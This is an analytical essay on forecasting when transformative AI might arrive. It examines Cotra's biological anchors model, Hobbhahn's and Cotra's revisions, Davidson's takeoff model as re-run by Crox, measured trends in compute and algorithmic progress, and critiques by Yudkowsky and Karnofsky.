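Each change alone shortens the wait by a little over four years. Together they shorten it by a little under eight years, rather than eight and a half, because their effects multiply instead of adding. The wait is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes. Each change reduces the wait to about 83% of what it was, so both together reduce it to about 69%.

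Most of the time saved by changing the growth rates comes from faster algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve faster and the hardware doubling time stays at 2.5 years, the gap closes in 20 years. Slower hardware progress adds about seven months, or about six if the compute requirement is also lower. Hobbhahn's withdrawn assumption about hardware therefore made little difference to his median.

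Lowering the compute requirement moves all the dates in a forecast earlier by the same amount, while faster growth moves the later dates more. With steady growth, a requirement 1.5 orders of magnitude lower saves four years whether the original gap was three orders or fifteen. The faster growth rate shortens any wait by 17%, which cuts 1.4 years from the 8.3 needed to close a gap of three orders and 7 years from the 41 needed to close a gap of fifteen. This is a large part of why Hobbhahn's 75th percentile moved so much further than his 10th.

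The example understates the effect of the smaller model because it uses 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7. With 2.7, the gap closes in about 17 years from that change alone, or in 14 to 15 years if growth is also faster.

A second rough check uses Cotra's own numbers. In the previous section's hand calculation, with algorithms halving the requirement every three years, compute passed the medium-horizon median in 2046. Lowering that median by 2.7 orders of magnitude brings the date to about 2038. Hobbhahn's growth rates alone bring it to about 2040, and both changes together bring it to about 2034. The separate gains of eight and six years add up to fourteen, but the combined gain is only twelve. The shortfall is larger here partly because Cotra's budgets nearly stop growing in about 2042. Either change alone moves the date to before that slowdown, so the years saved by avoiding it count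 towards both separate gains but only once towards the combined gain.

The hand calculation gives a shift of twelve years, compared with sixteen in Hobbhahn's full model. It leaves out the spread within each anchor and the weights.

### What the anchor weights add

Hobbhahn cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He thinks gradient descent, which trains networks by working out from each error how to adjust every parameter, is far more efficient than evolution's random variation and selection. Developers can also supply human knowledge directly, skipping much of what evolution had to discover. He cut the weight on the genome anchor from 10% to 1% because he finds it implausible to treat a byte of the genome as equivalent to a network parameter.

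He doubled the weight on the lifetime anchor to 10%, because he thought Cotra had given too little weight to low compute requirements. In 2022 he thought it not completely implausible that a model like GPT-5, or a further successor to DeepMind's general-purpose agent Gato, could be transformative, though this was not his median estimate.

These new weights hardly change the median requirement in his best guess. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors still have a combined weight of 35%, because the genome anchor lost as much as the other two gained. The medium-horizon network has slightly more weight than before, so the median now falls slightly before the middle of that anchor's distribution.

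The changed weights affect the early and late percentiles more than the median. The lifetime anchor now gets twice as much probability, which makes the early percentiles earlier. The probability of needing more compute than the medium-horizon network falls from 35% to 30%, and much less of that is on the evolution anchor, which has an enormous compute requirement.

In the aggressive version, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have 56% of the weight. This also affects the median, because the 50% mark falls within the short-horizon anchor's distribution. On Cotra's figures, the short-horizon median is about three and a half orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one. In the invented example, closing a gap of that size takes nearly ten years.

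The Astral Codex Ten retrospective argues that the choice of anchors matters little. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This agrees with the calculation for Hobbhahn's best guess. The retrospective also argues that the differences between horizons matter little on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That claim is too strong, because anchors cancel out only if the weights on either side of the middle stay balanced, and a forecaster who moves the whole distribution down gets a much earlier date. One forecaster who replaced only Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement reported a median of about 2030.

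### How much to trust the revision

Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements before finding out how they changed the median, and that he would have argued for later dates if they had pointed that way. He also acknowledges that he may have misunderstood something in Cotra's report or made a mistake when changing her code.

When plausible settings can give either 2030 or 2050, some critics suspect that forecasters start with a date in mind and look for parameters that produce it. A forecaster who had reached 2030 by adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet replied that the reverse was true, and that working with the model had changed their intuitions. Neither side can prove its account, but readers can check the individual inputs. Some, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, are much easier to check than others.

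Hobbhahn himself thought the output was overconfident and shared Barnett's objection to fixed halving times. Astral Codex Ten also highlights this warning, and suggests that a formal test with distributions might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress.

In his independent impression, he tried to correct for the problem by hand. Its median is 2041, five years later than his best guess, because he also wanted to allow for wars, pandemics, financial crises, regulation and unknown obstacles. The model includes none of these, so he accounted for them by adjusting the anchor weights. As a result, the 30% on the short-horizon network, for example, doesn't represent how likely he thinks that anchor is to be right. He tells readers to ignore the weights in that column and look only at the final dates.

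Hobbhahn also cites two intuitions as reasons to take short timelines seriously: AI had progressed faster than he expected, and people who work on it full-time tend to have shorter timelines. The second is weak evidence. Those people know more about AI than outsiders, but they also choose the field partly because they expect a lot from it, and they influence each other.

The earliest part of the aggressive forecast has held up worst. It gave about a 15% probability that the compute would be affordable before 2025, which Hobbhahn describes as the hypothesis that scaling transformers up by one more order of magnitude, with some added engineering, would be enough. Developers have since gone well beyond one order of magnitude, and no economy is growing by 20–30% a year as a result. This makes it less likely that so little compute was enough, but it doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because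 the compute could be affordable without anyone having trained the right model.

### Cotra's 2022 update and the lower bar

Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022, mostly for reasons other than the changed assumptions that moved the model's median to 2036. In 2020 she had given transformative AI a 15% probability of arriving by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Her new figures were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. These were personal probabilities, not a new run of the model, although her 2020 view had been close to the model's output.

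Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for how capable a transformative model must be. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Such a model would add a huge number of scientists to the world and greatly speed up technological progress. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work in AI research. Suppose the field is ten years away from building an AI scientist at its current pace. If AI systems first make AI research ten times faster, the remaining work would take only one year. The world would then change almost as soon as if the AI scientist had come first.

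This makes the requirement smaller, because a system that automates one field can probably be smaller than one that automates all of them, and can probably learn from shorter examples. Cotra's case for long horizons had rested on the need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and she now doubted that the first transformative systems would need that ability. Developers have vast amounts of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a published biology paper leaves out most of the thinking behind the experiment. Many improvements in AI are also small changes to a network or its training procedure, which a system can try one after another.

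Her argument assumes that human labour is what limits AI research. One critic replied that compute is a serious bottleneck even in small experiments, and more so in the large ones that set records. The language models that had recently beaten forecasters' expectations on tests of mathematics and general knowledge used fairly simple methods and a great deal of compute. Automating the researchers would not supply more compute. Another reader doubted that small changes would add up to much once the easy ones had run out, and thought a new learning algorithm would be as hard to find as a discovery in any other science.

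If these critics are right, automating AI research is still a milestone, but it comes longer before any economic transformation than Cotra supposed, so a forecast of that milestone would be a poor substitute for a forecast of rapid growth.

Several of her other reasons fit into the original model more easily.

She explicitly gave weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Such a model would have a horizon of about one subjective second, whereas her short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds. This lowers the compute requirement by another 1.5 orders of magnitude, which moves the date four years earlier in the invented example.

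She also found that her starting figure for hardware was nearly ten times too low. Correcting it is a one-time change that doesn't affect the rate of improvement. In the example, it reduces 25 years to about 22.

She also thought her growth rates should respond to investment, whereas her 2020 model only extended past trends. If AI products make money, companies will put more into chips and research than the trend implies, and AI systems that are not yet transformative could take over part of the research. She and Hobbhahn agree on this point, since he wanted to include the same loop under algorithms.

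She judged that the previous two years had given considerably stronger reasons for earlier dates than for later ones. Larger models had kept improving, as she had thought 80% likely, and scores on several tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted. The reasons for later dates were the extra data that the Chinchilla result called for and the fact that companies were selling fewer products based on language models than she had expected. She was writing a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

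She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look bad, which was a reason to move too little. But most people around her already believed in short timelines, and for two years they had criticised hers for being too long and hardly ever for being too short. She admitted she was less curious than she should have been about objections from economists and others who would have called her timelines too short.

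Readers also found it odd that the new numbers imply a 3.75% chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year through the 2040s. Someone who reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it just a 20% chance of arriving in the next decade. Cotra defended some decline because training budgets in 2022 were low enough to grow very quickly, and each year of growth lets developers afford more of the range of possible compute requirements. By the 2040s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars and could not keep raising budgets at that pace. One reader accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and that spreading it over many possible years would make the curve smoother.

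### Medians that belong to different events

Hobbhahn's revision moved the date from 2052 to 2036, and Cotra's moved it from 2050 to 2040. The two new dates are for different events. Hobbhahn changed the compute requirement and the growth rates but still estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra also changed which event the date refers to.

Researchers can check an assumed growth rate against measurements every year. They can't measure the compute requirement until somebody trains a transformative model, though each large run that falls short makes the lowest estimates less plausible. No measurement can correct the definition of transformative AI, and a forecaster who adopts a lower bar may get an earlier median without having learned anything about the speed of AI progress.

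Both forecasters later gave even earlier dates, but each had again changed the event being forecast. Cotra at one point put 25% on 2028 and 50% on 2031 or 2032, for a milestone substantially weaker than the transformative AI of her 2020 report. In December 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that even his aggressive version now seemed too conservative, and that his median was 2030 or earlier. He gave much of the credit for changing his mind to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with whom he had discussed the model, because Kokotajlo's intuitions had so far matched events better than his own. Hobbhahn also saw a substantial chance that an AI able to automate most current jobs would exist before 2026, a date that has now passed.

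Hobbhahn's "2030 or earlier" is his median for AGI. He said he was mostly confused about transformative AI because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. So the gap of six years or more between his AGI date and the model's 2036 median doesn't measure how far he had revised the model's inputs.

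## What measured growth in compute and algorithms does to the date

Cotra and Hobbhahn had to guess how fast budgets would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve. Researchers have since measured all three. Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest training run in 2025 was almost exactly right, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. All the growth rates she assumed for later years are lower than those measured so far.

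### Training runs, budgets and prices

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10^25. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI listed it in mid-2026 as the largest known training run. Larger runs may exist, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

Training compute grew 5,000-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in about five years, or 5.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend across many leading language models shows fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of regularly updated statistics, also reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.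 The cost figure is less certain than it looks, since an older page, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, put it at 2.4-fold a year.

Cotra's forecast budget and price for 2025 would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's total. But she expected budgets to jump up to 2025 and grow much more slowly afterwards. Her rates after 2025 work out at 1.4-fold a year for spending and 1.3-fold for FLOP per dollar. Together they give 1.9-fold annual growth in training compute, compared with a measured rate of about fivefold.

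### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models, and their results differ widely.

The most widely used estimate, threefold a year, comes from an Epoch AI study of how efficiently text and vision models trained over time. Crox lists the weaknesses that Epoch acknowledges: the study has few data points, combines different evaluations, and can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

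Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach about 3.5-fold a year by another route. They start from a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. They assume that the horizon Y is a power law in effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the algorithmic gain:

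log Y = α + γ (log A + log C)

The estimate of γ comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so A stays fixed and any rise in Y comes from C. The growth rate of A is then the growth rate of Y divided by γ, minus the growth rate of C. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The evidence is thin, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

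*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts results from many tests on a common scale and gives a higher figure of about sixfold a year. Estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold come from tracking how little compute later models need to match a score that a leading model reached first. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which doesn't help anyone trying to surpass the best existing model. Forecasts of transformative AI depend on progress at the frontier, so the 16-fold to 60-fold estimates probably overstate the relevant rate.

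Selection can bias any of these comparisons. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, part of the gain from algorithms looks like a gain from compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If developers who are short of compute work hardest on efficiency, the estimate comes out too high.

Progress has also been uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two large steps: the transformer, which replaced an older type of network in 2017–2018, and the Chinchilla correction of 2022. It attributes a huge gain to the transformer and notes that this gain grows with the size of the training run. An annual rate averages such jumps with many small improvements, and it would fall if training runs stopped growing, because some of the gains depend on scale.

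A threefold gain each year halves the compute requirement about every seven and a half months. The halving time was more than twice as long in both Hobbhahn's best guess and the image-recognition study behind Cotra's forecast, and Cotra assumed an even longer one.

### Davidson's model and Crox's re-run

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published the Takeoff Speeds model, a successor to Cotra's model. It adds a feedback loop in which algorithms improve faster once AI can do part of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

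The loop works through what Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. He supposes that an AI able to do 20% of the world's work needs about 10,000 times less effective compute than an AI able to do all of it, and that an AI able to do 1% needs a hundred times less than that. As developers cross the gap, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the rest of the crossing. Investors respond too, and spending starts to grow faster at "wake-up", the point in the model when AI can do about 6% of economic tasks and 20% of AI research.

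An AI counts as able to do a task if firms could profitably hand the task over within a year of making it a priority. The model's date is therefore when AI becomes able to do the tasks, regardless of how many firms have handed them over.

The online version of the model gives 2040. Crox re-ran it with newer inputs. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the online version, compared with the 12-fold he took from Epoch's data. The model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, with each doubling of effort yielding 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To reproduce the threefold annual rate for algorithms, he therefore had to assume that effort grows 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

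He also lowered the compute requirement. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. With Davidson's gap, those estimates imply that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, down from 10^36 in the original model.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks |
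|---|---|
| Original online version | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then worked through scenarios outside the interactive model. In the central one, compute growth slows and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. An aggressive scenario reaches it in 2026 and a conservative one in 2035. His headline of "around 2030" is roughly the average of these dates. The aggressive scenario's prediction that AI will be able to do every task by the end of 2026 is almost certainly wrong.

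Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole move to 2030 to Epoch's numbers. Crox says they explain about half of it, and the rest comes from the lower requirement, which he calls the more debatable change. To support the lower requirement, he cites interviews with AI researchers and RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, on which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers working for four hours. Neither source gives a percentage of research work, and he says that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the result substantially. The requirement is that percentage multiplied by Davidson's gap, which is also a judgement, so the requirement is itself a judgement. Without the lower requirement, the measured inputs bring the date only to 2034.

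The feedback loop matters much less in the re-run. It brought Davidson's median forward by about ten years, but Crox finds that it brings his central date forward by only one or two. At 12-fold growth a year, developers would cross the last four orders of magnitude in under four years even without the loop, so it can save little time.

### How much each input matters

In his retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the measured growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. He says Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold in total. That is probably a slip, because it repeats the figure for compute alone. Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Crox gives for Davidson's model.

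A short calculation shows what the difference does to the date. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with five years of threefold algorithmic gains, is worth

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

in 2020 terms. The table counts forward from the middle of 2025. The first requirement is roughly what the medium-horizon anchor needs with Hobbhahn's smaller model, the second is Cotra's median for that anchor, and the third is a round number slightly above it.

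| Growth in effective compute per year | 6 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 2032 | 2039 | 2041 |
| 3.6-fold | 2030 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |

Faster growth also makes disagreement about the requirement less important. An extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table and one year at the fastest.

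All the rows start from the same measured position, so they leave out the error Cotra's forecast had accumulated by 2025. At her rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training compute would be worth only about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, nearly 80 times less than the measured position. From there, her growth rates bring compute to 10^35 FLOP in about 2046. Correcting only the algorithmic rate, for both past and future years, moves the date to 2033. Correcting only the later growth of training compute, to 3.6-fold a year, moves it to 2037, and correcting both moves it to 2031.

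This supports Alexander's claim that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. It also shows that she greatly underestimated future growth in compute, though this had caused no error by 2025.

Alexander attributes Cotra's mistake about algorithms partly to the task behind her estimate. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Her estimate came from image recognition, which was an easy task, unlike advancing the frontier of AI.

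The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned about this kind of problem years earlier, mainly objecting that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, someone can eventually afford any requirement, even one as large as all of animal evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress had little research behind it. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs largely determine the result, but focused on the wrong input.

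An error in a growth rate distorts a forecast more than an error in a starting figure, because it compounds. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, points out that rough estimates built from several guesses usually work because the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give an answer wrong by a factor of four or five. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was wrong by only a little over a factor of two, but she applied it every year, so the error kept growing.

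The same calculation gives very different dates for different estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute keeps growing 3.6-fold, effective compute passes 10^35 FLOP in 2028. If algorithms improve 16-fold a year, it passes that level in late 2026. At 60-fold, Grok 4 would already have passed it, but Grok 4 did not transform the economy. Either the catch-up rates don't hold at the frontier over five years, or 10^35 FLOP isn't enough, or effective compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

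Forecasters have also moved compute-based dates later. Hans Moravec, an early user of the method, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised this to 2040 (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues find that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. They want independent institutions to test the assumptions of such models as thoroughly as those of a climate model.

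### Whether the growth can last

The 2031 date requires effective compute to keep growing more than tenfold a year. The physical compute component is already growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the world's chips doubles every year.

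The largest training run's share of the world's compute could still rise somewhat. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half the world's total. A single run also uses little of a developer's compute budget. In a reply to a comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an estimate of $400 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the company's compute bill for 2024 was $7 billion. If the leading developers doubled their share of the world's chips, and one run took half of a developer's compute instead of about 6%, the largest run could grow about 17-fold relative to chip supply, which equals about four years of annual doubling. This estimate is generous because developers also need chips for experiments and customers.

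Developers have also been training models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and if they stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, a data centre or power plant costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so each delay also postpones the next decision. OpenAI's stock of compute,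 worth over $15 billion in 2025, was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch expects the longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The delays may turn out shorter. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size normally take one to two years. Epoch's argument also applies more directly to a developer's total compute than to its largest training run. That run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by using a bigger share of the total.

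The hardware for near-term growth already exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 30% of their full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, that many chips would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, eight times Grok 4's training total. That is roughly where the fivefold trend should be by late 2026, but no published estimate shows that anyone has used a whole data centre this way.

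Power sets a later limit, which Crox puts at about 10^29 FLOP for a training run. Chip production and training data would limit runs to around 10^30, and communication between chips to about 10^31. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the power limit in late 2029. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, a run of that size would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is far above the requirement with Hobbhahn's smaller model but only a fiftieth of 10^35. Developers can ease the power limit by spreading a run over several sites, so it is more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

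Money may run out at about the same time. Crox estimates that if the trend continued to around 2030, data centres for training and serving a leading AI model would cost about $600 billion. He thinks companies are unlikely to spend that much unless AI already looks very close to AGI. One economic model, which Epoch describes as dubious, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. But when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

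A slowdown in compute could also slow the algorithms. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon also halve.

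In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, models that complete month-long tasks half the time are projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For models that complete them 80% of the time, the projected delay is seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth would also push back the 2031 date. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until mid-2028, and the exponential growth rate of compute then halves, so that compute grows 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute reaches 10^35 in 2032. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year and reaches 10^35 in 2034.

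Davidson and Whitfill et al. make opposite assumptions about what holds research back. In Davidson's model, AI that does research speeds up progress. Whitfill et al. leave research labour out of their model, so in it a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips for their experiments. Whitfill et al. accept that this rules out rapid progress from software alone, and that their forecast would fail if such progress began.

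### Whether a training total still measures capability

All these calculations assume that more effective training compute means a more capable model. Since 2024 developers have found two other ways to improve a model. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The other is to let the finished model do much more computation on each question by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The compute used for reinforcement learning belongs in the training total if analysts can estimate it, but the compute used to answer questions doesn't, because the model has already been trained.

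*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10^25 for the later GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, from a summary by Anthropic's model Claude that credits them to Epoch AI. If they are right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most half the compute it had used for GPT-4.5 and about two and a half times what it had used for GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

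Capability growth did not slow to match. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

People disagree about how badly this damages Cotra's method. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that some new technique would make her calculation irrelevant before its date arrived. The reply to Alexander argues that using compute for answering is such a technique, because it changed the relationship Cotra relied on between training compute and capability. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

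A commenter on the reply takes a position closer to Alexander's. The commenter argues that longer reasoning gave developers about two years of progress almost free, but can go only so far because on hard tasks it soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter adds that reinforcement learning improved models quickly partly because developers had used so little of it before. On this view, the new methods gave a one-time gain. At 10.7-fold growth a year, two years of progress equals a roughly hundredfold increase in effective compute, which would move a date like 2031 two years earlier without changing the growth rate afterwards.

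The faster rise in Epoch's index has lasted about two years, which is some evidence against a single jump, though developers may have needed that long to get the full benefit of one. If the faster pace continues while the largest known training run stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, forecasters will need to count more than training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to estimate how the leading developers divide their compute among research, training and answering users.

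## What lies between affordable compute and a transformed economy

Even if training compute remains a good guide to capability, somebody still has to turn an affordable training run into a working system and put it to use. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn guesses that engineering the model, training it and waiting for the economic impact takes zero to four years in total, which shifts his median from 2036 to between 2036 and 2040. He doesn't break the guess down by step.

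The training run takes months. If the chips aren't in place, building a large data centre adds two to three years, according to the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section. A developer that starts building only when it can afford the run will therefore have used most of the four years by the time training begins. The delay could be zero only if the chips, the training method and the data were ready in advance and customers adopted the system almost at once. Developers prepare some of this early because they keep scaling up methods they already use, but nobody can say how long it will take to find a method that doesn't exist yet.

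### Something for the model to practise on

A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that the developers of GPT-3 were lucky with their data, because people had already written an enormous amount of text that could be used to train a model to predict the next word. No similar data exists for many harder tasks. The commenter doesn't know what data would be enough for AGI, short of the complete history of life on Earth, and concludes that a forecast based on compute leaves out a large part of the problem.

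Another commenter replied that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could, for a tenth as much, employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each to build practice environments and collect examples. The first commenter thought that buying data looks easy only because the datasets people know about, such as translated texts, were easy to make.

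The five years in this optimistic example already exceed Hobbhahn's whole range, so the work would have to start before the compute became affordable. Developers have some reason to start early, because better data also improves the models they sell in the meantime. The reinforcement learning they have used since 2024 depends on large sets of practice problems, so they can clearly make such problems for some kinds of tasks, though tasks whose results take a year to appear are harder to practise.

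Cotra's model allows for this problem only indirectly, through the 10% probability she assigned to requirements beyond the evolution anchor. The second commenter treats about half of that, 5%, as an allowance for missing data and practice environments, and suggests that anyone more worried could raise the 5% to 25%.

### Whether another method would make the date useless

Cotra thought transformative AI might come from a different method than the one she modeled, but argued that her median estimate would still be useful. She wrote that by the time one method is affordable, somebody may well have used it or a cheaper one. If her method works, other methods can only bring the date forward, which would make her probabilities too low.

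She also considered obstacles, such as missing datasets and robustness testing, that instead make TAI less likely, especially in the first few years. After weighing these factors informally, she treated the output as a rough central estimate of when TAI would arrive. Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were too low.

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI needs at each level of knowledge. He thinks forecasters can graph the available compute, but have no good way to measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much compute each level requires. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if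 the law were true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

His main historical example is Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI by 2010. Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and expected AGI once supercomputers reached that speed. They did in 2008, but nobody knew how to build an AGI with them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the compute requirement can be estimated from biology. A brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as useless to someone who knew how the first AGI worked. Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as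 it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power level. He thinks computation is a much better basis for comparison than power, and that human engineers can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge through its rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objects that new methods do more than reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that were all they did, and the compute requirement halved every two to three years, researchers using 2006 techniques and about fifty times as much compute could have matched any result from 2021. But researchers in 2006 could hardly train networks with many layers and had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models, whereas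 a developer today would probably train one larger model.

The imagined Open Philanthropy speaker asks whether the model at least gives a soft upper bound, an amount of compute that would probably be enough. Yudkowsky denies this too, because he doubts that the method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. The speaker points out that he can't also call the 2050 date predictably too late, since a method that doesn't work gives no reason to expect AGI before then. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He replies that the anchors are very little evidence about the date, and that he thinks 2050 is too late for unrelated reasons.

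Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with networks of the same general type, which counts against his suspicion. This evidence is imperfect because part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Astral Codex Ten finds that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened by 2026. It credits him for a different argument, that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers tired of waiting found something better. The first now looks more likely, but nobody has built AGI yet.

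### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky agrees that Cotra's model describes a way of building TAI that developers almost certainly won't follow. He expects narrow systems to make money first, which would bring in more research funding and more data on how people work with AI. The systems would gradually take on broader tasks until some combination of them automated enough science to be transformative, without any single giant training run. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which try to include every major factor and predict a particular temperature. He uses Cotra's model to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend.

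| By the end of | Karnofsky's probability of TAI | Range he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 90% |

For 2036, he starts from the model's plausible scenarios in which the compute is affordable by then. He thinks the model understates this possibility, since profitable AI products could attract investment that speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. But every case he has heard for such an early date depends on several uncertain things going right. The compute will probably cost too much if training requires long examples, and even if it doesn't, fifteen years may be too short to assemble the data and practice environments.

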